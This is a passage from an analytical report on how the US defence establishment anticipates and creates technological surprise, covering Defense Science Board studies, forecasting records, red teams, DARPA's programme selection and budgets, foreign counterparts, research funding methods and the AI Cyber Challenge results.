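The Board also asked for a permanent red team of five or six people to challenge the Pentagon's highest-level strategy. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had already set one up in 2009, but only for that year's defence review. A permanent team followed 11 years later. Its founding directive, the Department of Defense's *OSD Red Team* (2020), lets the team's director advise the Secretary directly, without the usual coordination with other offices, which might water down the advice. The Department of War's *Direct Report Offices* page still lists the team, but the team's advice is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether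 anyone follows it.

The Pentagon was thus more willing to adopt the Board's ideas for reacting quickly and thinking like an adversary than its idea of an office to choose among warnings, although the Board thought choosing was the main problem. The Navy's experience suggests that an office alone might not have helped. According to the National Research Council, the Navy opened an office to look for gaps in its capabilities, gave it too little money, staff and authority to be effective, and later closed it. In January 2026 the War Department (2026) announced that the Defense Science Board would merge with another advisory board.

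### Ten regrets for 2028

Ten years after its study of capability surprise, the Board tried to name the threats that mattered most. The Defense Science Board (2019) asked which capabilities the Pentagon might neglect and regret neglecting by 2028. It chose ten areas:

- defence against ballistic and cruise missiles, against insiders, and against autonomous systems
- superiority under the sea and in the "information environment"
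- resilience of the defence industry, of satellite navigation and timing, and of the electrical grid
- biology and related technologies, and awareness of maritime security

By late 2026, several of these worries had proved justified. Clark and Patt, of the Hudson Institute think tank, report that Russia changed the flight paths of its Iskander missiles to evade Ukraine's American-made Patriot defences, and that drones entering Poland and other NATO countries forced the alliance to find new countermeasures. In 2023 a young member of the Air National Guard leaked hundreds of secret documents to an online chat group. American factories could not make artillery shells nearly as fast as Ukraine fired them. Russian jamming of satellite navigation disrupted civilian flights around the Baltic. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of energy companies,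 probably to prepare for sabotage in a war.

That makes six areas out of ten with two years to go. The other four are harder to judge because much of the evidence is secret (as with submarines) or there is no agreed measure (as with the information environment).

Six out of ten is less impressive than it looks, because the areas are very broad and the Board gave no probabilities and no test for what counted as a regret. Some of the problems were also well known by 2018. For example, Edward Snowden had taken a huge number of secret files from the National Security Agency in 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Science Board on Avoiding Strategic Surprise* lists the eight areas in the Board's previous study of strategic surprise, and four of the ten 2018 areas (missile defence, undersea warfare, satellite navigation and insiders) overlap with them. The 2018 list is mostly a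 reminder of known dangers that the Pentagon had been slow to address.

The Board left machine learning to a companion study of ten technologies, and the list of regrets includes AI only as autonomous systems that someone else might use against the United States. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it meant that a planner who read only the list would have prepared for drones and not for other threats from AI. AI now bears on at least three other areas on the list, since a model that finds software flaws can threaten the grid and the defence industry's factories, and one that writes convincing text can be used for propaganda.

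### How forecasts of technology have scored

Forecasting tournaments avoid the vagueness of such lists. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, as Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts. Tetlock went on to collect experts' predictions and score them. In a tournament, every question has a deadline and a clear test, and forecasters answer with probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score,

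B = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Tetlock's team won it with thousands of volunteers, and by his own account beat a control group by about 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The team called its best 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". The result shows that some people forecast better than others and that teamwork and careful averaging help. But most of the questions closed within a year, and a tournament can only cover events that someone thinks to ask about, which almost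 by definition leaves out the most surprising ones.

AI models can now do much of this work. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly tests AI programs against ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled humans on its own test (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). An agency could therefore use AI to answer thousands of questions cheaply every day. But the questions it cares about most are often conditional, such as whether a rival would deploy a weapon sooner if the United States restricted chip exports. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) lists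 conditional forecasting among the abilities that AI forecasters have yet to demonstrate.

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that when those leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

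| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
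| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

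He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would slow partway back to the older trend. He also misread benchmark scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that keeps doubling soon becomes high.

Todd's results have a bias that he does not mention, because in October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not too high. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, for example, might still prove too optimistic. The misses are also not independent, because one unexpectedly steep trend could produce all of them. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Planners should probably expect a new AI capability to arrive before the experts' median date, but armed forces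 may take years to use it.

### Red teams and scenario exercises

Red teams can suggest questions that nobody has thought to ask forecasters. The Board says their jobs include playing the adversary, inventing plausible threats and challenging assumptions. A red team working on AI might get an open-weight model, a small budget and a month to find a way into a base's supply system. Success would show that such an attack was possible, though not that a rival was planning one.

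The Board's best example is the Navy's programme to protect its ballistic-missile submarines, which was more than 35 years old in 2008. Its staff look for any technology that might let an enemy find the submarines, whether or not a rival is known to have it. They have a protected budget and access to intelligence and secret programmes closed to most officials. The National Research Council chose the same programme as a model, along with a long-standing Air Force red team, and attributed their success to stable funding, expert staff and visible support from senior leaders. But its committee had learned about the submarine programme largely from Navy officials, and neither study compared results with and without a red team. The Board's table of past surprises offers a little more support. When Soviet submarines became much quieter, the United States was prepared because it had expected such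 a capability "in general".

Other evidence is less encouraging. In 2003 the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* called the Pentagon's record of using red teams "mixed at best". The Board's 2008 study found that red teams often lacked independence, skill or knowledge of the adversary's culture, and that many worked too far from decision-makers. In 2013 the DoD Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* found that cyber red teams had not reported weaknesses effectively, and that the organisations they tested had not fixed all of them. Red teams can find weaknesses, but an agency gains little unless someone has the duty and the money to fix them.

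In a scenario exercise, participants play governments, companies or armies and respond to an imagined series of events. These exercises can reveal practical problems, such as two offices each expecting the other to shut down a compromised AI system. There is little public evidence that they improve forecasts, and the designer's assumptions can easily determine the outcome. Understanding AI describes a role-playing exercise at a conference in Berkeley, where many of the guests already expected AI to surpass humans soon. Its organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Participants may learn more about the consequences of his view than about whether it is right. His view has held up fairly well, since Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

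### Which alarms deserve action

Even a good screening process produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare. Suppose an agency has a list of 200 possible threats, of which 4 are real. Its analysts catch 80% of the real ones and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They will flag 3.2 real threats on average (80% of 4) and 19.6 false ones (10% of 196). The share of alarms that are real is therefore

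3.2 / (3.2 + 19.6) ≈ 14%.

About six in seven alarms are false, even though the analysts are right about 90% of the time. If only 1 of the 200 possible threats were real, only about 4% of alarms would be true.

An alarm with a 14% chance of being real may still deserve action. If p is the chance that the threat is real, L the loss it would cause and C the cost of preparing, then preparing is worthwhile when

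p × L > C,

assuming that the preparation would prevent the whole loss. If preparing costs $50 million, the loss has to exceed about $356 million. A flagged threat that could cost $200 million is not worth the money, while one that could cost $10 billion easily is.

The agency can also check its alarms again, as the Board proposed with capability projection. Suppose the second check is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. The 200 threats then fall into three groups:

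| Result of the checks | Number of threats | Chance that each is real | Loss that justifies spending $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 177.2 | 0.5% | More than $11 billion |
| Flagged, then rejected | 18.3 | 3.5% | More than $1.4 billion |
| Flagged and confirmed | 4.5 | 57% | More than $88 million |

The second check cuts the list of alarms from about 23 to fewer than 5, but it also rejects an average of 0.6 real threats. That trade-off is worthwhile when the potential losses are moderate. When they are very large, the agency should prepare even for threats that its analysts have rejected or never flagged, provided that the preparation is cheap enough.

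The assumption of independent mistakes matters because if both checks rest on the same false belief, the second will mostly repeat the errors of the first. One such belief, before DeepSeek's R1, was that China could not build advanced AI without the best chips. A second team is more useful if it uses different evidence and does not know the first team's conclusion.

In practice nobody knows how many threats on a list are real, and it is hard to put a price on lives or a lost war. The cost of a response is easier to influence. The National Academies' *Prioritization, Option Development, and Decision Formulation*, a chapter of the 2013 Navy study, advises planners to think of as many responses as possible before screening them for cost and effectiveness. Halving the cost of a response halves the loss needed to justify it. The Board argued in 2019 that deterrence is almost always cheaper than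 defence, but its public summary gives no figures. Its 2008 study had pointed out that deterrence is difficult when nobody can tell who attacked, which is often the case with hacking.

Some preparations also work against many threats at once. A $50 million measure that protected against ten of the flagged threats would stop 1.4 real ones on average, and would pay for itself if each of those would otherwise cause a loss of $36 million. Training troops to fight without their networks or satellite navigation is one such measure, because it helps whether the cause is a jammer, a missile or an AI model that has found a flaw in the software. After a later Board study, its chairman, Paul Kaminski, told reporters that the Pentagon was "not doing nearly enough" to prepare for such conditions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

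## Choosing which breakthroughs to attempt

To surprise a rival, an agency has to bet on technology that does not exist yet, and most such bets fail. DARPA contracts its research out to universities and companies and has no laboratories of its own, so its main decision is what to fund.

At DARPA, programme managers usually make the first choice of which breakthroughs to attempt. These officials, mostly scientists and engineers, design research programmes, pick the teams and recommend stopping the work if it goes badly. Bonvillian, in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, counts 97 of them in 2018 and gives their usual term as three to five years. A manager starts from the breakthrough he or she wants, works back to the research that might lead there, and then has to convince an office director and the head of the agency. The short terms keep bringing in managers with new ideas, but give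 each of them little time to finish anything.

Each of DARPA's six technical offices also publishes open calls for proposals, called broad agency announcements (BAAs). The Defense Sciences Office, which stays closest to basic research, issued its latest on 28 August 2026. In the *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), the office says it tries to create surprise by "pushing technology toward its fundamental scientific limits". It tries to prevent surprise by "understanding the path commercial R&D is taking", since it expects adversaries to build new capabilities from whatever technology is available. Creating and preventing surprise are hard to separate in AI, because companies are also pushing towards those limits.

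The office will not pay for work that mainly improves existing technology. It judges proposals first on scientific merit, then on how much they would help to create or prevent surprise, and last on whether the cost and schedule are realistic. To score well on merit, an approach must be both innovative and feasible. This is difficult because the more original an idea is, the less evidence there can be that it will work. Researchers must send a short summary before a full proposal so that the office can check whether the idea fits its current portfolio. This saves people from writing long proposals in vain. It could also discourage someone with an unfamiliar idea, although the office says it welcomes proposals in areas it has not considered.

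### Heilmeier's eight questions

George Heilmeier, an electronics researcher who had worked on the first liquid crystal displays, ran DARPA in the mid-1970s. In an interview recorded by DARPA (2007), he recalled that some universities felt entitled to the agency's money. One visitor told him that his job was just to get them the money, not to ask questions. Heilmeier and his staff settled on a standard set of questions, which became known as the Heilmeier Catechism. According to DARPA's *Research*, every programme still begins by answering them.

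DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. They are easier to follow when applied to a real programme, such as Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), one of DARPA's current programmes in AI:

1. *What are you trying to do, without any jargon?* DARPA wants to speed up pure mathematics greatly by building an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. An abstraction might be a definition or an intermediate result that makes many other proofs easier.
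2. *How do people do it today, and what are the limits?* Mathematicians break a hard problem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and try to prove those. DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* describes finding good lemmas as slow manual work that depends on knowledge and experience.
3. *What is new, and why should it succeed?* The AI would suggest the lemmas as well as prove them. DARPA takes recent advances in AI as a sign that this may be possible, and in its call for proposals DARPA excludes research that would only improve current methods.
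4. *Who cares, and what difference would success make?* Many technologies rest on mathematics. The military benefit would be indirect, since a theorem might one day help to break a code or design a radar, but nobody can say in advance which theorem.
5. *What are the risks?* The AI might prove results without finding ideas that anyone can reuse. Companies might also reach the goal first.
6. *How much will it cost?* One team will receive $5 million, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). NYU counts 13 teams in the first group. If all the awards were the same size, they would total $65 million, though they probably differ.
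7. *How long will it take?* The UCLA award lasts three years.
8. *What are the midterm and final "exams"?* Some teams build the AI, and others measure how well it handles professional-level mathematics. DARPA regards working out how to measure this as a major challenge in its own right.

Some of these answers were out of date within months. The UCLA team announced its award in April 2026, and in a listing last updated on 13 May, DARPA still described a wide gap between AI and research in pure mathematics. By September, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and nearly mastered FrontierMath. DARPA may still get something valuable from expMath, because the proof of a famous theorem does not always contain an idea that helps with the next one. But a manager who answers the second and third questions only at the start can spend three years closing a gap that a company has already closed, so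 in AI it would make sense to answer them again every few months.

Heilmeier's wording was a little stricter than today's list. He asked what difference success would make "to national security", where DARPA now asks only what difference it would make, and he wanted a plan for reducing the risks. When the interviewer asked how many projects had survived the questions, he could not remember, and thought it more useful to ask how many had changed as a result. That is plausible, but he was recalling his own reform 30 years later. The list also has no question about how a rival would respond or how soon it could copy the result, which is an odd omission for an agency meant to create and prevent surprise.

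### Where the ideas come from

Heilmeier's questions are useful only once somebody has an idea. In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta traced nine programmes to their origins and found no single process. Some began with senior officials, others began with a programme manager, and a few were the next step in a field DARPA had supported for years.

The idea for stealth aircraft came from near the top of the Pentagon. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, suggested to Robert Moore of DARPA that they develop an aircraft that would be very hard to detect by radar, heat, sound or eye. Myers called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in a play. Soon afterwards Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research, complained in a memo about the lack of innovation and invited radical ideas. Moore proposed Harvey in response.

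DARPA then asked aircraft makers how they would do it. Most offered slight improvements, but DARPA wanted to shrink the radar reflection by a factor of ten or more. It had not asked Lockheed because it did not think the company made that kind of aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project, offered to take part without pay, and won the prototype contract a year or so later. The Air Force was reluctant because it expected a stealthy aircraft to perform badly and had other projects to pay for. Heilmeier refused to go ahead without its support, which Currie obtained by promising that the money would not come from existing Air Force programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. DARPA's best-known success depended on a company it had not invited and a powerful supporter in the Pentagon, and it could easily have lacked either one.

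DARPA's leaders also initiated an AI programme that ran from 2003 to 2008. Anthony Tether, the agency's director, and Ronald Brachman, who ran its information-processing office, wanted a software assistant that would learn from its user. They had already received proposals when DARPA hired David Gunning to manage the programme. Brachman's team set a clear test by plotting the assistant's performance with and without learning. Congress threatened to cancel the unusually large programme, but Brachman successfully defended it. SRI, the research institute that led the main project, later used the technology to develop Siri, which Apple bought. A version made for DARPA's own programme managers never passed the agency's certification process for its computers.

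Managers have more say in basic science. Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician at Stanford, thought that topology, the study of shapes that survive stretching and bending, could reveal patterns in large sets of data. Benjamin Mann, a National Science Foundation official who had known Carlsson in graduate school, arranged a lecture and made sure a DARPA manager, Douglas Cochran, attended. Cochran paid for a small trial, which DARPA calls a seedling, and used the prospect of a full programme to recruit Mann to DARPA. The seedling revealed patterns that existing methods had missed, Tether approved the programme, and Mann ran it. Mann later became a vice president of the company Carlsson had founded to sell the method.

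People in a small network like this can spot talent quickly because they know one another's work. They can also overlook anyone they don't know, as DARPA overlooked Lockheed, and a manager may judge a friend's proposal too kindly. Cheney and Van Atta found that many managers came from, and returned to, the same few laboratories, universities and institutes. Their study can't show how often this does harm, because they chose programmes that were easy to find out about, which favours successes, and mostly relied on one interview for each. Many of the programmes also date from periods when Congress or the director interfered more than usual. DARPA has since become more systematic, with open calls and formal milestones, but Cheney and Van Atta say its institutional memory is still weak.

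### The budget and the 2026 reorganisation

The latest official figures are in the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's list of its research spending. DARPA also gets money from two other sources, a budget law of 2025 and a separate fund for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system. In billions of dollars:

| | 2025 (spent) | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
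| DARPA's regular budget | 4.409 | 4.322 | 5.039 |
| Extra from the 2025 budget law | – | 0.467 | – |
| DARPA's part of the Golden Dome fund | – | 0.698 | 0.174 |
| Total | 4.409 | 5.486 | 5.214 |

On its website, DARPA compares its regular request of $5.039 billion with the $4.322 billion Congress enacted for 2026, an increase of 17%. But with all three funding sources included, the total would fall by 5%. The regular request is about 1.5% of the $344 billion the Pentagon wants for research, development and testing in 2027.

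Until 2025 the Pentagon listed much of DARPA's spending by field, such as electronics or sensors. It now uses broad headings such as "Warfighting Performance". The largest heading, at $1.62 billion, covers manufacturing, maintenance, supply chains and logistics. DARPA can probably move money between fields more easily under these headings, but outsiders can no longer see from the tables how much goes to electronics, and AI has no separate line.

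On 20 May 2026 DARPA renamed its Information Innovation Office, which runs much of the agency's work on AI, the Information Processing Techniques Office, after the office Licklider led in the 1960s (DARPA, 2026). Besides AI and computer security, it will study how to protect very large systems such as power grids and supply chains. Before the change, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) reported that the office's open call for proposals also covered the defence of software and information.

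DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office became the Multi X Office. It used to concentrate on components such as chips and now works on whole systems as well. DARPA lists "economies of the future" among its aims, alongside disrupting present and future battlefields.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Pentagon's six innovation bodies under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. Under a memo from that month, DARPA concentrates on "military-unique" technology, while the Defense Innovation Unit handles commercial technology and the Strategic Capabilities Office works on new ways of operating, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*.

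The division should reduce duplication, but it fits AI badly. Companies build the frontier models, and a programme like expMath is far from "military-unique". If officials applied that phrase strictly, DARPA would lose some of its most original work in AI. The January memo also gives Michael authority over the Pentagon's technical direction. Putting one person in charge makes it easier to stop bad programmes, but also good ones which that person doubts.

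### Why an agency may prefer long shots

Suppose a programme costs $60 million and has a 10% chance of success. If failure is worth nothing, the programme is worth attempting when success would be worth more than $600 million. An equally expensive programme with a 90% chance needs a result worth only about $67 million, but a result that almost anyone could have predicted is unlikely to surprise a rival. Heilmeier looked for what he called silver bullets, which could be something nobody had been able to do before, about ten times the performance for the same price, or the same capability for less money.

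A single long shot will probably fail, so an agency needs several. If each of n independent programmes has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Ten programmes with a 10% chance each would cost $600 million and give

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

The agency can do better by paying in stages. Suppose that a $20 million first stage shows which programmes are promising, that 30% of them pass to a $40 million second stage, and that a third of those succeed. Each programme still has a 10% chance of success (30% of one third), but its average cost falls to

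$20 million + 0.3 × $40 million = $32 million.

The same $600 million now funds about 18 programmes, and the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. DARPA's seedlings work this way, moving an idea from what the agency calls "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

The calculation depends on the agency's willingness to stop the other 70%. A manager who has persuaded a director to start a programme may not want to recommend ending it, and the researchers are even less likely to want it to end. The agency also needs some spare money. On average 5.4 of the 18 programmes would pass the first stage, and the budget covers six, but there is a 28% chance that seven or more would pass. If the agency then funded only six, its overall chance of success would drop slightly, to 84%.

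First-stage tests also reject some programmes that would have succeeded. If they rejected a third of these, and the agency still sent 30% of all programmes to the second stage, the chance of at least one success would be 71%. The tests would have to reject about 40% of the programmes that would have succeeded before the agency would do better with ten unstaged programmes. These errors matter most for the strangest ideas, which may look worst after a short trial.

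A much larger problem is that programmes can fail for the same reason. Suppose that all of them rely on one assumption, such as that a certain kind of AI model will keep improving, and that the assumption has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each programme has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. The average is still 10% per programme, and in the staged version the costs stay the same if the assumption affects only the second stage. The portfolio, however, is far weaker:

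| | Ten unstaged programmes | 18 staged programmes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 65% | 85% |
| All rely on one assumption | 45% | 49% |
| Half rely on one assumption, half on another | 56% | 68% |

If all the programmes rely on the same assumption, the chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many there are. Splitting the 18 programmes between two unrelated assumptions raises that chance far more than adding another 18 that rely on the first.

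AI research projects share many possible causes of failure. A dozen teams may build on the same open-weight model, use the same scarce chips and test their work on the same flawed benchmark. They may also share a belief about what will work, as Turek's remarks about the scaling hypothesis suggest. The small network that Cheney and Van Atta describe is another shared cause, since people with similar training tend to find the same ideas promising. A director with strong tastes can have the same effect. An agency could check for shared causes by listing the assumption most likely to make each programme fail and counting how often each assumption appears.

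The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it is not absurdly low. Bonvillian cites the historian Alex Roland's suggestion that 85% of DARPA's projects miss their planned goals. Projects that miss their goals can still produce something useful. DARPA's Cold War Assault Breaker programme never delivered the complete system for striking distant targets that it set out to build, but it produced the technology behind a radar aircraft and a missile that the armed forces later used.

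Heilmeier wanted DARPA to pursue long shots but also to solve some ordinary military problems quickly. He said that the armed forces then "don't laugh as hard" when the agency comes back with a plan for an invisible aeroplane.

### How other countries choose

China's leaders have said publicly that they fear technological surprise. In the official English version of its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, the government warned of risks from "technology surprise and growing technological generation gap". The Chinese wording is sharper, because the term for technology surprise is *jishu tuxi* (技术突袭), and *tuxi* ordinarily means a surprise attack or raid. The danger it describes is therefore an attack that someone makes using technology. The Chinese text also describes the gap as "being widened" (被拉大), which suggests more strongly than "growing" that other countries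 are pulling ahead.

The warning comes in a passage about the army's own weaknesses, including its unfinished mechanisation, and the paper then says that the People's Liberation Army lags far behind the world's leading forces. It reads as the worry of a country trying to catch up. A government that wants more money for its army also has reasons to stress such a worry, so the passage is better evidence of what China's leaders wanted people to hear in 2019 than of what they privately expected.

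Three years earlier, Xi Jinping had reorganised the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces, and placed a Science and Technology Commission directly under it. The new commission sets strategy for defence research and coordinates it with civilian science as part of military-civil fusion, a national policy under which universities and private companies are supposed to share technology, people and facilities with the armed forces. In 2018 the new commission set up a small team in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, to find useful commercial products quickly.

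A body so close to the top can set many institutions to work on one goal and keep them at it for years, which DARPA's short-term managers cannot do. It can also draw on civilian AI companies without first persuading them that military work is worthwhile. But it probably finds it much harder than DARPA does to drop the leadership's favourite projects or defend ideas that senior officers dislike. If the centre picks the wrong approach, institutions across the country may all follow it. The commission publishes little about how it selects individual projects, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

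Russia copied DARPA more openly. A law of October 2012 created the Advanced Research Foundation to support high-risk defence research that might produce very new results. The foundation sets up temporary laboratories inside existing institutes, universities and companies, which makes it easier to get new work out of old Soviet institutes without reforming them. Its projects have included FEDOR, a humanoid robot that flew to the International Space Station in 2019, and Marker, an experimental robotic vehicle. But in its early years the foundation's annual budget was less than $150 million, enough to start only one or two $60 million programmes a year. With so few projects, it has good reason to choose ones that will at least produce something it can show. Russia also has fewer private technology companies to draw on, and since 2022 sanctions have made advanced chips harder to get.

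In 2018 France instead put its Defence Innovation Agency under the directorate that buys the armed forces' equipment. Its researchers can find out early what the buyers want and have a shorter path to a contract. The drawback is a reluctance to upset existing plans, which the National Academies committee saw in large military organisations. Perhaps to counter this, the agency hired science-fiction writers and illustrators to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060, for a project called Red Team. Their work may widen the range of ideas the agency considers.

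Israel's Directorate of Defense Research and Development belongs to both the defence ministry and the armed forces, and many of its staff have served in the units that will use their work, so they hear about problems quickly. Its best-known success, the Iron Dome system for shooting down rockets, owed much to Brigadier General Danny Gold, who backed it in the mid-2000s when many officers were sceptical. The state comptroller later criticised him for starting full development before he had the necessary approvals. The case supports letting a determined official take risks, but people remember it because the system worked, and breaking the rules would be a poor model if the project had failed. An agency under constant pressure from current threats may find it hard to protect research that will take 15 years.

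Japan first tried DARPA's methods outside defence. Its cabinet office ran a programme for high-risk research called ImPACT. Cheney and Van Atta, in a study written for a Japanese government agency, describe it as partly inspired by DARPA. In October 2024 the defence ministry opened its own institute for breakthrough research in Tokyo, with programme managers modelled on DARPA's. The institute can learn from 60 years of American experience, but it lacks the community of researchers that grew up around DARPA. Many Japanese academics have refused military work since the Second World War, and in 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its long-standing opposition to military research. A programme manager at the institute may therefore choose an excellent problem but find that the researchers best able to solve it will not apply.

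## Getting the research done by companies and universities

Once a programme is approved, its manager needs a team to do the research. The agency publishes the problem, compares the answers, and agrees terms with the universities or companies it chooses. How it pays strongly affects who applies. A start-up with a good idea may not know how to write a government proposal, and few professors can pay for two years of work in the hope of a prize.

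### Four ways to pay for research

| | Who can realistically take part | Time until money arrives | Who owns the results | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agency announcement | Universities and defence companies; small companies mostly as partners | Often six months or more | Usually the team, with a free licence for the government | The problem will take years and has no obvious solution |
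| Other transaction | Commercial companies, including ones that avoid defence contracts | Two or three months at best | Negotiable | The Pentagon wants a prototype from a company that dislikes its usual rules |
| Small exploratory award | One research group or a start-up | About three months | Depends on the agreement | A cheap experiment could settle whether to spend more |
| Prize contest | Anyone who can afford to lose | After winning, which may take years | Set by the contest's rules | Judges can score success objectively |

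DARPA usually solicits research through a broad agency announcement, in which it describes a problem and each team proposes its own solution. In an ordinary purchase, the government specifies what it wants and companies compete to supply it. Proposals responding to an announcement describe different work, so reviewers judge each one on its merits and do not have to rank them against one another.

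If a team's short summary gets an encouraging reply, the team writes a full proposal with milestones and a detailed budget. If the agency selects the proposal, a contracting officer negotiates the terms. Universities and defence companies have staff who mostly handle proposals and contracts. A small company often does better as a subcontractor to a larger one, because the larger company deals with the government's accounting rules. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small companies can normally patent what they invent with federal money, while the government may use the invention without paying.

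Some companies will not accept those accounting rules or the government's standard claims on their software. An agency can instead offer them an "other transaction", an agreement that is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant and so is exempt from most procurement law. Congress gave NASA this power in 1958 and DARPA in 1989. If the agency held a competition for a prototype and the prototype works, the Pentagon can order production without a second competition. The law generally requires these agreements to give a significant role to a company new to regulated defence work, a small business or a non-profit research institution. If they don't, the companies normally pay a third of the cost.

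Other transactions are quick because so many of their terms are negotiable, but this flexibility is also their main risk. An official in a hurry may sign away the right to modify software and discover years later that only its maker can fix it. The company that built the first prototype can also be hard to replace.

Small awards work best when researchers can apply for them quickly. DARPA's AI Exploration programme, which began in 2018, offered up to $1 million for 18 months of work and aimed to start projects within 90 days of announcing a topic. A million dollars is enough for a few researchers to test an idea, but far too little to train a frontier model.

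An agency that runs a prize contest does not need to know in advance which teams are capable. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best vehicle travelled about seven miles, and DARPA awarded no prize. The next year five vehicles finished a similar course, and a team from Stanford won $2 million. The teams in the first contest had still paid for their vehicles. Contests are therefore a poor way to fund basic research, which has no defined endpoint at which to award a prize, and they are almost useless for secret work.

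### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA worked with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health research, to hold a contest to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, says the contest was open to the public and allowed no human help while the systems ran.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written partly by contestants, gives the fullest account. The teams' systems worked on real open-source programs in C and Java, including the file-transfer tool curl. The organisers had planted flaws in most of these programs. A system had to search a whole program or a recent change to it, and prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It then had to patch the flaw without breaking anything else. It also judged whether alerts from other scanning tools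 were genuine, and linked findings about the same flaw.

A proof earned up to two points, a patch up to six, a judgement on an alert up to one, and a correct set of links up to seven. Proofs, patches and judgements lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers also reduced a system's score on each challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. If r is the share that were right, the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit the formula

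multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4.

A system that was right half the time kept about 94% of its points.

After a semifinal with 42 teams, DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of seven finalists. In the final, in August 2025, Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, won $1.5 million. These prizes total $22.5 million, or about $536,000 per semifinal team, enough to pay perhaps two or three engineers for a year. A team with average prospects therefore needed another reason to enter, such as publicity or research it wanted to do anyway. DARPA also gave seven small companies $1 million each at the start, which reduced their financial risk.

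DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results:

| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

Early reports gave the final figures as 77% and 61%, because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. Some of the improvement since the semifinal probably came from changes to the contest. In the semifinal, systems could patch only flaws they had found themselves, and they ran in a much more restrictive computing environment.

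The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, according to CyberScoop. The maintainers of one C program had found and fixed its flaw at about the same time.

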